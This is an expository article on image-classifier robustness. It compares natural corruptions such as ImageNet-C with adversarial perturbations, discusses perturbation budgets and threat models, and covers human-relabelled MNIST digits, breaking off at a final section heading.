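# Natural distortions, adversarial perturbations and how severe a robustness test should be

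## Two kinds of altered input and three choices behind every test

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "school bus". Its robustness is the extent to which its answers stay correct when something alters the photograph. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied two kinds of alteration, largely in separate literatures. The first is the damage that weather, cameras and file formats do to pictures. The second is changes that someone computes to make a particular classifier fail. Nearly all of this work concerns images, although *AgentHijack* (2026) applies the idea of average performance under corruption to software agents that operate a computer.

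A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, and we make two altered copies of the photograph. The first has fog added. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) creates such fog with an algorithm that generates a new random cloud-like texture for each image, without using any classifier. If the classifier mislabels the foggy copy, it has failed under a condition that any car camera will encounter. Its error rate over thousands of foggy photographs estimates how often it would fail in fog of that density, to the extent that the generated fog resembles real fog.

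The other copy looks untouched. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such copies for GoogLeNet, an image-classifying neural network. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then changed it by 0.007 in that direction. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and it changed the network's answer. Such a failure proves that the model misclassifies an image almost identical to the photograph, but it doesn't measure how often a camera would produce that image.

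Random noise of the same size does far less than an adversarial perturbation. A linear model shows why. It multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so with enough inputs many invisible changes add up to a large one. Random noise raises the sum as often as it lowers it, and its expected effect is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained networks on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial images. Networks trained on random noise of equal size still misclassified 86 to 90 percent, while training on adversarial perturbations cut the error to 17.9 percent.

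The pixel pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input found by searching for one that makes a given model fail. Corruptions, such as the fog, are degradations chosen without reference to the model under test, and they also include noise, blur and compression.

### Distances and budgets

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Let x stand for the image, y for its correct class and f for the classifier, so that f(x) is the output. A change is another list δ of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. Its size is usually a p-norm:

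$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2 this is the ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two points. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single number. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change a test allows, measured by a chosen distance.

*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 as common budgets for CIFAR images. The two budgets allow quite different changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget lets a single number change by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

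Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because, they argued, a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the camera or the file format to record. That argument covers changes of less than 1/255 but not changes as large as 8/255, and Siedel and colleagues point out that researchers have found it hard to justify any exact threshold of visibility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still defines an adversarial example by a norm and a radius.

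The human label is the class that people assign to an image, including "cannot tell". Most tests don't collect it for the altered image. They reuse y, the label of the original, on the assumption that the alteration was too slight or too harmless to change the label people would assign.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Average-case robustness is the share of correct answers when changes are drawn at random from a stated distribution. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it, for a set C of corruptions and a distribution D of labelled images, as

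$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

In words: draw a corruption c as often as it occurs in the world, apply it to images from D, and record how often the classifier is right. Worst-case robustness is correct behaviour under every change in an allowed set. The corresponding accuracy within a budget ε is

$$A_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

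Hendrycks and Dietterich print a slightly different version, which minimises over δ outside the probability. Taken literally, their formula applies the same δ to every image. In practice, attackers compute a new δ for each image, as the formula above assumes.

Suppose the test set holds one photograph, the tester allows ten equally likely changes, and the classifier errs on two of them. Average-case accuracy is 8/10, or 80 percent. Worst-case accuracy is 0, because the photograph counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. If the two harmful changes instead have a probability of 1 percent each, average-case accuracy rises to 98 percent and worst-case accuracy stays at 0. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between these two extremes. It requires correct behaviour under all but a small stated fraction of the allowed changes, called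 the tolerance here. With ten equally likely changes, the photograph passes if the tolerance is 20 percent and fails if it is 10 percent.

Worst-case accuracy takes the worst result among the changes to each photograph, then averages over photographs. If a classifier fails on at least one of ten changes to one photograph but withstands all ten on another, its score is 50 percent. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) criticizes current practice because a robust accuracy of 90 percent at ε = 4/255 gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

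The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are enough to estimate the average. Random draws are nearly useless for the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a failure. The tester has to search for failures, and the search may miss them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore run an attack algorithm and report the system's accuracy under that attack. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower than this but not higher, and three re-evaluations that Gilmer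 and colleagues cite found 18 proposed defences weaker than first reported.

Some methods avoid the search by proving that no change within a given distance alters the output. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn against overinterpreting these proofs, called certificates, in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right, so a classifier that assigns every image to the same class would be certified on every image. Rotations and shifts of the image also usually fall outside the certified distance.

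### Family, selection and strength

Whoever designs a robustness test makes three separate choices. The first is which family of changes to allow, either arbitrary changes to pixels or the effects of weather, optics and file handling ("physical effects" for short). The second is how to pick a change from that family, either at random or by searching for one that makes the model fail. The third is how strong the change may be. The fogged stop sign and the pixel pattern differ in all three, although the phrase "natural versus adversarial" suggests a single contrast.

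Other combinations exist. Siedel and colleagues drew pixel changes at random from within a fixed p-norm distance, without searching for harmful ones. Even noise that people could barely see raised a standard network's error on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, by about 12 percent relative to its original value of 23.2 percent. Conversely, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built a suite of attacks that goes beyond small p-norm changes, arguing that real adversaries are unlikely to confine themselves to these. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) lists fog, snow, elastic distortion and JPEG compression among its attacks, each with a calibrated maximum size.

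| | Picked at random | Picked by search |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary pixel changes** | Siedel and colleagues: uniform noise within a set distance | Goodfellow and colleagues: a pattern computed from the model's own gradients |
| **Physical effects** | Hendrycks and Dietterich: fog, snow, blur, compression | Kang and colleagues: fog and snow that a search shapes to cause an error |

The rows overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich include Gaussian noise because low light produces it in cameras, but mathematically it is a random change to arbitrary pixels and closely resembles noise within an ℓ2 distance.

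The table is most useful for comparing scores. Suppose a network scores 60 percent on random fog and 5 percent on pixel changes found by search. The gap could come from the family, the search or the strength. To find out which, a tester has to hold two of these choices fixed and vary the third.

### What an attacker may submit

A search makes sense as a security test only if an attacker could gain by running one. Gilmer and colleagues took up this question in 2018, starting with five constraints on what an attacker can submit.

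With an *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. A *content-preserving perturbation* also starts from a given image, but the change may be as visible as the attacker likes as long as the content stays the same. For example, a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. With *non-suspicious input*, the attacker has no starting image and may build anything that a person would take for genuine. For example, someone barred from a building might wear a disguise that has to fool both a camera and the guards. *Content-constrained input* only has to carry some payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code. *Unconstrained input* can be anything the attacker wants, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

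Their example of content preservation is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. An automated system compares streams with the original broadcast and shuts down copies. The pirate must alter the video enough to evade the system while keeping the fight watchable. The alteration can be obvious, because the viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate a cropped picture or a thick border. Real pirates do this, sometimes by filming a television screen.

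Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original input, and found no compelling case. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had adopted the rules closest to that constraint, in which the attacker starts from a random image and can change it only within a small p-norm budget. Those papers most often cited the example of a subtly altered stop sign that misleads a self-driving car. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works on every model. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down.

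They also ran a small experiment on the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits, a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. When they altered only background pixels, leaving each digit and a margin around it intact, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries. People could still read the digits, so an attacker who only had to preserve the image's content would have beaten this defence without knowing anything about its internals.

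Later evidence from industry supports the same conclusion, though it is thin. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages from among some 9,000 cases that had left a security company's commercial detector uncertain in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were out of distribution, meaning unlike the detector's training data. However, an incident report would seldom show whether an attacker had computed gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that no such attacks occurred.

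The critique has limits, some of them raised in the paper itself. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence which raises the error on ordinary images makes a system less secure, because an attacker can submit unaltered images until one fails. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that security depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it, and the gradient method finds one directly. Carlini and colleagues accept that p-norm budgets match real threats poorly but defend them as a minimum. They argue that a model that fails on small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though a model that withstands them may well fail too. This holds where the attacker is free to make small changes among others, as the boxing pirate is. It does not show that defenders should work on small changes before they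 deal with attacks like the bag over the stop sign. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, also treat robustness within a p-norm budget as necessary but not sufficient, and describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

Small perturbations are worth studying even when no attacker is involved. If a determined search finds no failure, that is strong evidence that chance will not produce one either, which is useful for a system that must almost never fail. Small perturbations also expose a difference between networks and people, since they can reduce a network that matches human accuracy to random guessing. And if the change is slight enough, the tester knows the right answer for the altered image without having anyone label it. Gilmer and colleagues accept these points in substance, but advise presenting such work as a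 contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

### Why strength matters

An adversarially perturbed input can reuse its original label only if the perturbation budget is small. For corruptions, too, what a score means depends on their strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that noise can be "benign or destructive" depending on its severity, so their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies each corruption at five strengths. A test with only thin fog would give a high score to a classifier that fails in thicker fog through which a driver could still see the sign.

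Making the test stronger brings the opposite error, and no p-norm budget avoids both. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show this with a photograph of a rose hip. They apply Gaussian noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, almost the full range of a pixel, and the picture still shows a rose hip. A fourth change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. A budget large enough to include the noise and the blur also includes the fourth change, so a classifier can get a perfect score only by answering "rose hip" to an image that no longer shows one. A smaller budget avoids this problem but also excludes harmless changes that a good classifier should withstand.

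The problem also occurs at standard budgets, which are large enough to turn some handwritten digits into other digits. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network that reached 73.71 percent accuracy under attack, a record at the time, and finds that people also misclassified many of the attacked images that the network got wrong. The worst-case formula doesn't account for such images, because it compares every answer with y, the label of the original photograph. If people can no longer tell what an altered image shows, a classifier that declines to answer agrees with them, but the formula counts it as wrong.

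## ImageNet-C: fifteen corruptions at five fixed strengths

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to rank image classifiers. To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich took ImageNet's validation photographs, which are kept apart from the training images, and applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to them. These fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, such as bit errors cause)
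- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 test conditions.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions absent from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so if they do. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions, one per group, for checking a model during development.

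The ImageNet-C paper gives no rule for choosing the five strengths and describes the range only as running from "negligible to pulverizing". The values are constants in the code. The library yamle contains an adapted copy, with separate constants for the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. For Gaussian noise, the code scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds a random number from a bell curve to each, and clips the result to that range. The constant is the standard deviation of the curve. For JPEG compression, the constant is the quality setting, where lower means more damage.

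| Constant | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| JPEG quality, ImageNet | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG quality, CIFAR-10 | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

A severity level is a position in a list, so the same number can stand for very different strengths. The harshest JPEG setting for CIFAR-10 is milder than the mildest one for ImageNet. Levels are not matched across corruptions either, so level 3 fog and level 3 compression can differ in strength. Benchmarks from 2026 try to fix this by measuring the strength of each level.

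*SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering a model's internal representations, leaves out level 5, the most severe in ImageNet-C, because the damage often hides the object. ImageNet-C counts a wrong answer on such an image as an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the classifiers of their day "decidedly subhuman" but give no human scores on the corrupted images. Later experiments with people measured how much of the visible range the benchmark covers.

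### Corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at level s. The corruption error (CE) divides the sum of these rates by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds to those on clean images:

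$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Averaged over the five levels of Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6 percent of images and ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, misclassifies about 70.9 percent, so ResNet-50 has a CE of 70.9/88.6, or 80 percent. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5 percent and ResNet-50's is 23.9 percent. Although ResNet-50 misclassifies fewer noisy images, the noise adds slightly more to its error, 47.0 points compared with 45.1 for AlexNet. Its relative CE is therefore 47.0/45.1, or 104 percent.

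Dividing by AlexNet's errors was meant to stop the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3 percent of images with impulse noise and 56.5 percent of those with altered brightness. If a network makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet on both, its error rate is 18.5 points lower on impulse noise and 11.3 points lower on brightness. After the division, its CE is 80 percent on both.

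The adjustment depends on how much each corruption hurts one old network, AlexNet. JPEG compression adds only 17.2 points to AlexNet's error, and dividing by such a small number inflates the relative score of any network that compression hurts more. SqueezeNet, a small network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images, has a relative CE of 229 percent on JPEG. Including JPEG raises its average relative CE from about 110 percent over the other 14 corruptions to 117.9 percent over all 15.

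Hendrycks and Dietterich start from a definition of average-case robustness that weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. The mCE also departs from this definition, because frosted glass counts as much as motion blur and every severity level appears equally often in the benchmark. The mCE can rank models, but it does not estimate how often a camera system would fail.

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 percent while the average relative CE rose from 100 to 105.0 percent. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because they made fewer mistakes on all images, and corruption reduced their accuracy by as much as before. This pattern no longer holds, and even in 2019 the larger ResNeXt-101 had a relative CE of 80.1 percent. The project's leaderboard, in a copy on ecosyste.ms, lists a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 53.6 percent and a clean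 error of 24.2 percent, so better training had cut errors on corrupted images by about 30 percent without improving accuracy on clean ones. Models trained on images from the web have since left little room for improvement on the benchmark.

### ImageNet-P and flipped predictions

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a classifier's answer is stable under changes too slight to count as damage. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, made with one of ten kinds of change. In one kind, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. Others rotate it, rescale it or gradually brighten it. With m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier gives different answers:

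$$\mathrm{FP}^f = \frac{\text{number of neighbouring pairs with different answers}}{m(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the total number of neighbouring pairs, n − 1 per sequence. Noisy frames do not build on one another, so in noise sequences each frame is compared with the clean first frame. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between 15.6 percent of pairs of neighbouring frames when the picture was gradually rescaled, even though nobody had searched for frames that would confuse it. Like a certificate, the flip probability does not measure whether an answer is right, so one network can be more stable than another but less accurate under corruption. VGG-19, a network from between AlexNet and ResNet, did worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 88.9 percent against 84.7, but had a lower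 mean flip rate, 66.9 percent against 72.8.

### Whether synthetic corruptions predict natural ones

Researchers use ImageNet-C as a substitute for photographs taken in real fog or snow, which are expensive to collect and label. They assume that a model that does better on simulated damage will do better on real damage, but gains on the 15 corruptions do not always carry over even to other simulated corruptions.

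The ban on training with the test corruptions still allows training with similar ones. Many training methods use augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph, for example, produces something like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how much this similarity matters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple image transformations. To compare a subset with a corruption, they recorded how each shifted the values in the last hidden layer of a separate network, then measured the distance between the corruption's average shift and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error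 rate, so networks tended to make fewer mistakes on a corruption when their training images came closer to it.

Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten of 30 new corruptions that least resembled the old ones. They set its strengths so that a ResNet-50 with standard training would have about the same error as on ImageNet-C, and its error was 58.1 percent on the old corruptions and 57.7 on the new. With Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to square patches of the image, the error was 49.3 percent on the old corruptions and 56.6 on the new, so the gain over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. For the method at the top of the leaderboard, which combines two broader augmentations, DeepAugment and AugMix, the gain fell from 17.1 points to 9.4. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the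 new corruptions, which suggests that these are not simply harder. An ImageNet-C score can thus overstate robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, by an amount that depends on how the model was trained.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned to unmodified photographs, with 204 models and 213 test conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a better classifier tends to score higher on every test set. From 78 ordinary models they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

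$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Their main natural test set was ImageNetV2, which other researchers made by repeating ImageNet's collection process with new photographs. Across the models outside the ordinary group, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For adversarial perturbations within a p-norm budget, the correlation was −0.05.

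These figures are strong evidence against treating an average over synthetic corruptions as a measure of general robustness. They provide little evidence about whether simulated fog predicts real fog, because ImageNetV2 contains different photographs from ImageNet but was not designed to have worse weather or optics. Taori and colleagues leave open the possibility that particular corruptions may predict particular natural changes.

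In reply, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) compared more closely matched simulated and real distortions in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. The agreement is good, but it covers only blur, and the paper doesn't claim that the error rates match. The paper also found that augmentation helped little when the change was geographic. A ResNet-50 trained to classify North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2 percent in North America and 56.7 percent in France. AugMix, the most helpful of the augmentations tested, reduced the French error only to 55.4 percent. French shopfronts differ in architecture, which a model can't learn from training on distorted pixels. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the disagreement with Taori and colleagues could be explained by how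 closely the synthetic changes resemble the natural ones, since each group compared different sets of both.

A different choice of corruptions might also make a benchmark better at predicting robustness to natural distribution shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, grouped 40 candidate corruptions by whether training on one made a network more robust to another. This gave six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. For each of several benchmark designs, they drew 1,000 random benchmarks and correlated 21 models' accuracy losses on them with the same models' losses on five natural test sets, which included drawings and objects seen from odd angles. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the mean correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they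 came from all six. Benchmarks with three corruptions from each of the six categories gave 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P.

Covering more kinds of damage evenly seems to help, but the advantage over ImageNet-C is small for a sample of 21 models. It also reverses on ImageNetV2, where the correlation was 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.785 for the new design. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. The two groups used different models, and Laugros and colleagues correlated plain losses of accuracy, without subtracting what clean accuracy predicts. They state that their models had comparable clean accuracy, but the models range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101, designs for which Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured clean errors of 30.2 and 21.0 percent. Some of the higher correlation may therefore reflect general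 accuracy.

The most direct recent comparison of synthetic and real corruptions is *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street photographs. They applied the 15 corruptions to other Cityscapes images at level 3 only, because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then compared the networks' scores on these images with their scores on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

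| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in and that researchers need not photograph real bad weather, but their figures for single conditions don't support so strong a conclusion. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it predicts. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption in the published code only makes images lighter. The correlations also compare raw scores, which can raise every figure in the table, including the 0.867 for snow, because a network that is better at street scenes in general will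 tend to do well on both sets.

Tests based on real camera failures could show more about how well ImageNet-C scores predict performance on real images, but they remain largely separate from the synthetic benchmarks. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that studies of these failures usually provide no common scheme for relating them to synthetic corruptions. For now, a better ImageNet-C score is reasonable evidence of better performance on real blur, but choosing a network for foggy roads still requires testing it on photographs of fog.

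## Handwritten digits that change class within the allowed distance

Tests against adversarial perturbations usually assume that an altered image still shows what the original showed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, checked this by asking people to label altered images. They used MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks were robust to large perturbations. For many digits altered within the allowed distance, people saw a different digit but the networks still gave the original label.

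### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x and h(x) the human label. Start from an image that the classifier gets right, and add a change δ no larger than the budget ε. The classifier can then go wrong in two ways:

$$\text{sensitivity error:}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ h(x+\delta)=h(x)$$

$$\text{invariance error:}\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x) \ \text{ and } \ h(x+\delta)\neq h(x)$$

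A sensitivity error occurs when a classifier changes its answer for an altered image but people do not. An invariance error is the reverse, and people must also see a definite new class, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count. Ordinary adversarial examples are supposed to be sensitivity errors, but standard tests don't check that people would still give the image its original label.

A test for invariance errors also needs a limit on how much an image may change. Without one, any unaltered 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 could count as an attack on an 8.

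### Turning an 8 into a 3

Tramèr and colleagues used two distances. One was ℓ∞, the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The other was ℓ0, the number of pixels that change at all. For ℓ0, their program altered a digit, say an 8, in five steps:

1. Collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Make rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies of them, within limits that leave each digit recognisable (20 degrees of rotation, for example, or a shift of 6 pixels).
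3. Choose the copy closest to the 8, such as a 3 that lies almost on top of it.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group these pixels into clusters.
5. Copy different combinations of clusters into the 8, and keep the result that a generative model of digits rates as most plausible.

The last two steps drop changes that do not affect which digit people see, and they halved the number of altered pixels on average. The successful digits differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

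For ℓ∞, the program picked a suitable target class, such as 7 or 4 for a 1, and aligned an image of that class in the same way. It then moved every pixel's brightness towards that of the target image, by at most the budget. At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel can brighten to 0.4 and a white one can darken to 0.6. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Neither method used the classifiers under test, so the same human labels applied to all of them.

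Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the digit agreed on a class other than the original one. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90 percent agreed on each of the other two. The table gives the share of altered digits that people assigned to a new class.

| Allowed change | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
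|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The program's figures are a lower bound on how many digits can change class within each budget. At a budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor could change the class of 88 percent of the digits, so a class-changing image exists for most digits even when the program doesn't find one.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the relabelled digits and counted how often their answers matched the new human labels. At a budget of 0.3, a network with no training against perturbations matched 33 percent of the labels. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 matched none, although its accuracy on the usual test at that budget is 92 percent. Across networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with the human labels fell as the training budget rose. Even training with budgets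 below 0.1 made the networks more prone to invariance errors. The network with no training against perturbations is hardly a better choice, since ordinary adversarial perturbations of 0.3 reduce its accuracy to zero.

### A valid proof of wrong answers

One of the networks came with a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to train a network so that its robustness is easy to prove. For each test digit, the method starts with the range of values each pixel can have within the budget, then computes layer by layer the lowest and highest value each unit could reach. At the output, this gives a lower bound on the original class's lead over each of the other nine. If all nine bounds are positive, no image within the budget can receive a different answer. At a budget of 0.4, the proof succeeded for about 87 percent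 of the test digits.

Suppose the network has a certificate for a photograph of a 3, and someone finds an image within the allowed distance that people read as a 5. The certificate is a correct proof, so the network must classify that image as a 3 too. The certificate therefore guarantees a wrong classification, but it still counts towards the 87 percent, which is measured against the original labels.

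When Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 digits that their program had altered at 0.4, it matched the original labels 96 percent of the time. It matched the human labels only 60 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 63 percent according to its results section. The 63 percent figure equals the share of digits that people had not relabelled. On the digits altered by hand, the network matched the human labels 12 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

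### Why no single budget avoids both errors

These results suggest that budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are too large for MNIST. A smaller budget would exclude most of the relabelled digits but also harmless changes, as with the noisy and blurred pictures of a rose hip described earlier. Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument.

For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class, and let x₂ be the changed image. Because pixel distances match human perception poorly, there is often another image x₁ that is farther from x than x₂ is but keeps the original human label. If x is an 8, x₁ could be the same 8 moved a few pixels to the side. An allowed distance below ε* leaves out x₁, so a classifier can pass the test and still make a sensitivity error on x₁. An allowed distance of ε* or more includes x₂, so a classifier that passes must make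 an invariance error on x₂.

The argument is stronger for a large budget, where the error on x₂ follows logically. With a small budget, the test doesn't rule out an error on x₁, but the classifier may still get x₁ right for other reasons, such as having shifted digits in its training data.

A distance *aligned* with human labels would remove the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if, for every image x, all images of the same class as x are closer to it than any image of another class.

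The idea of the proof is to build a perfect digit classifier from an aligned distance. The classifier measures how far a new image is from ten labelled examples, one of each digit, and chooses the label of the closest. This label is always correct because alignment guarantees that the closest example has the same class as the new image. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, defined as 0 between two images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

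The lemma covers every measure of similarity, including the scores that set severity levels for corruptions. If one threshold on such a score separated the changes that preserve the human label from those that destroy it, for all images and all kinds of change, the score would already contain a solution to the recognition problem. But alignment is an extreme requirement, since a photograph of a black cat must be closer to every other photograph of a cat than to any photograph of a dog. A severity score for one task and a few corruptions only has to put images that people can still label below images that they can't. The lemma doesn't rule out such a score, but its designer has to check it against human answers, as the work on human-tolerated ranges in car recognition does. Alignment isn't sufficient either, because a distance that is 0 within a class and 1 between classes is perfectly aligned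 but can't rank light fog below dense fog.

### Whether digits are a special case

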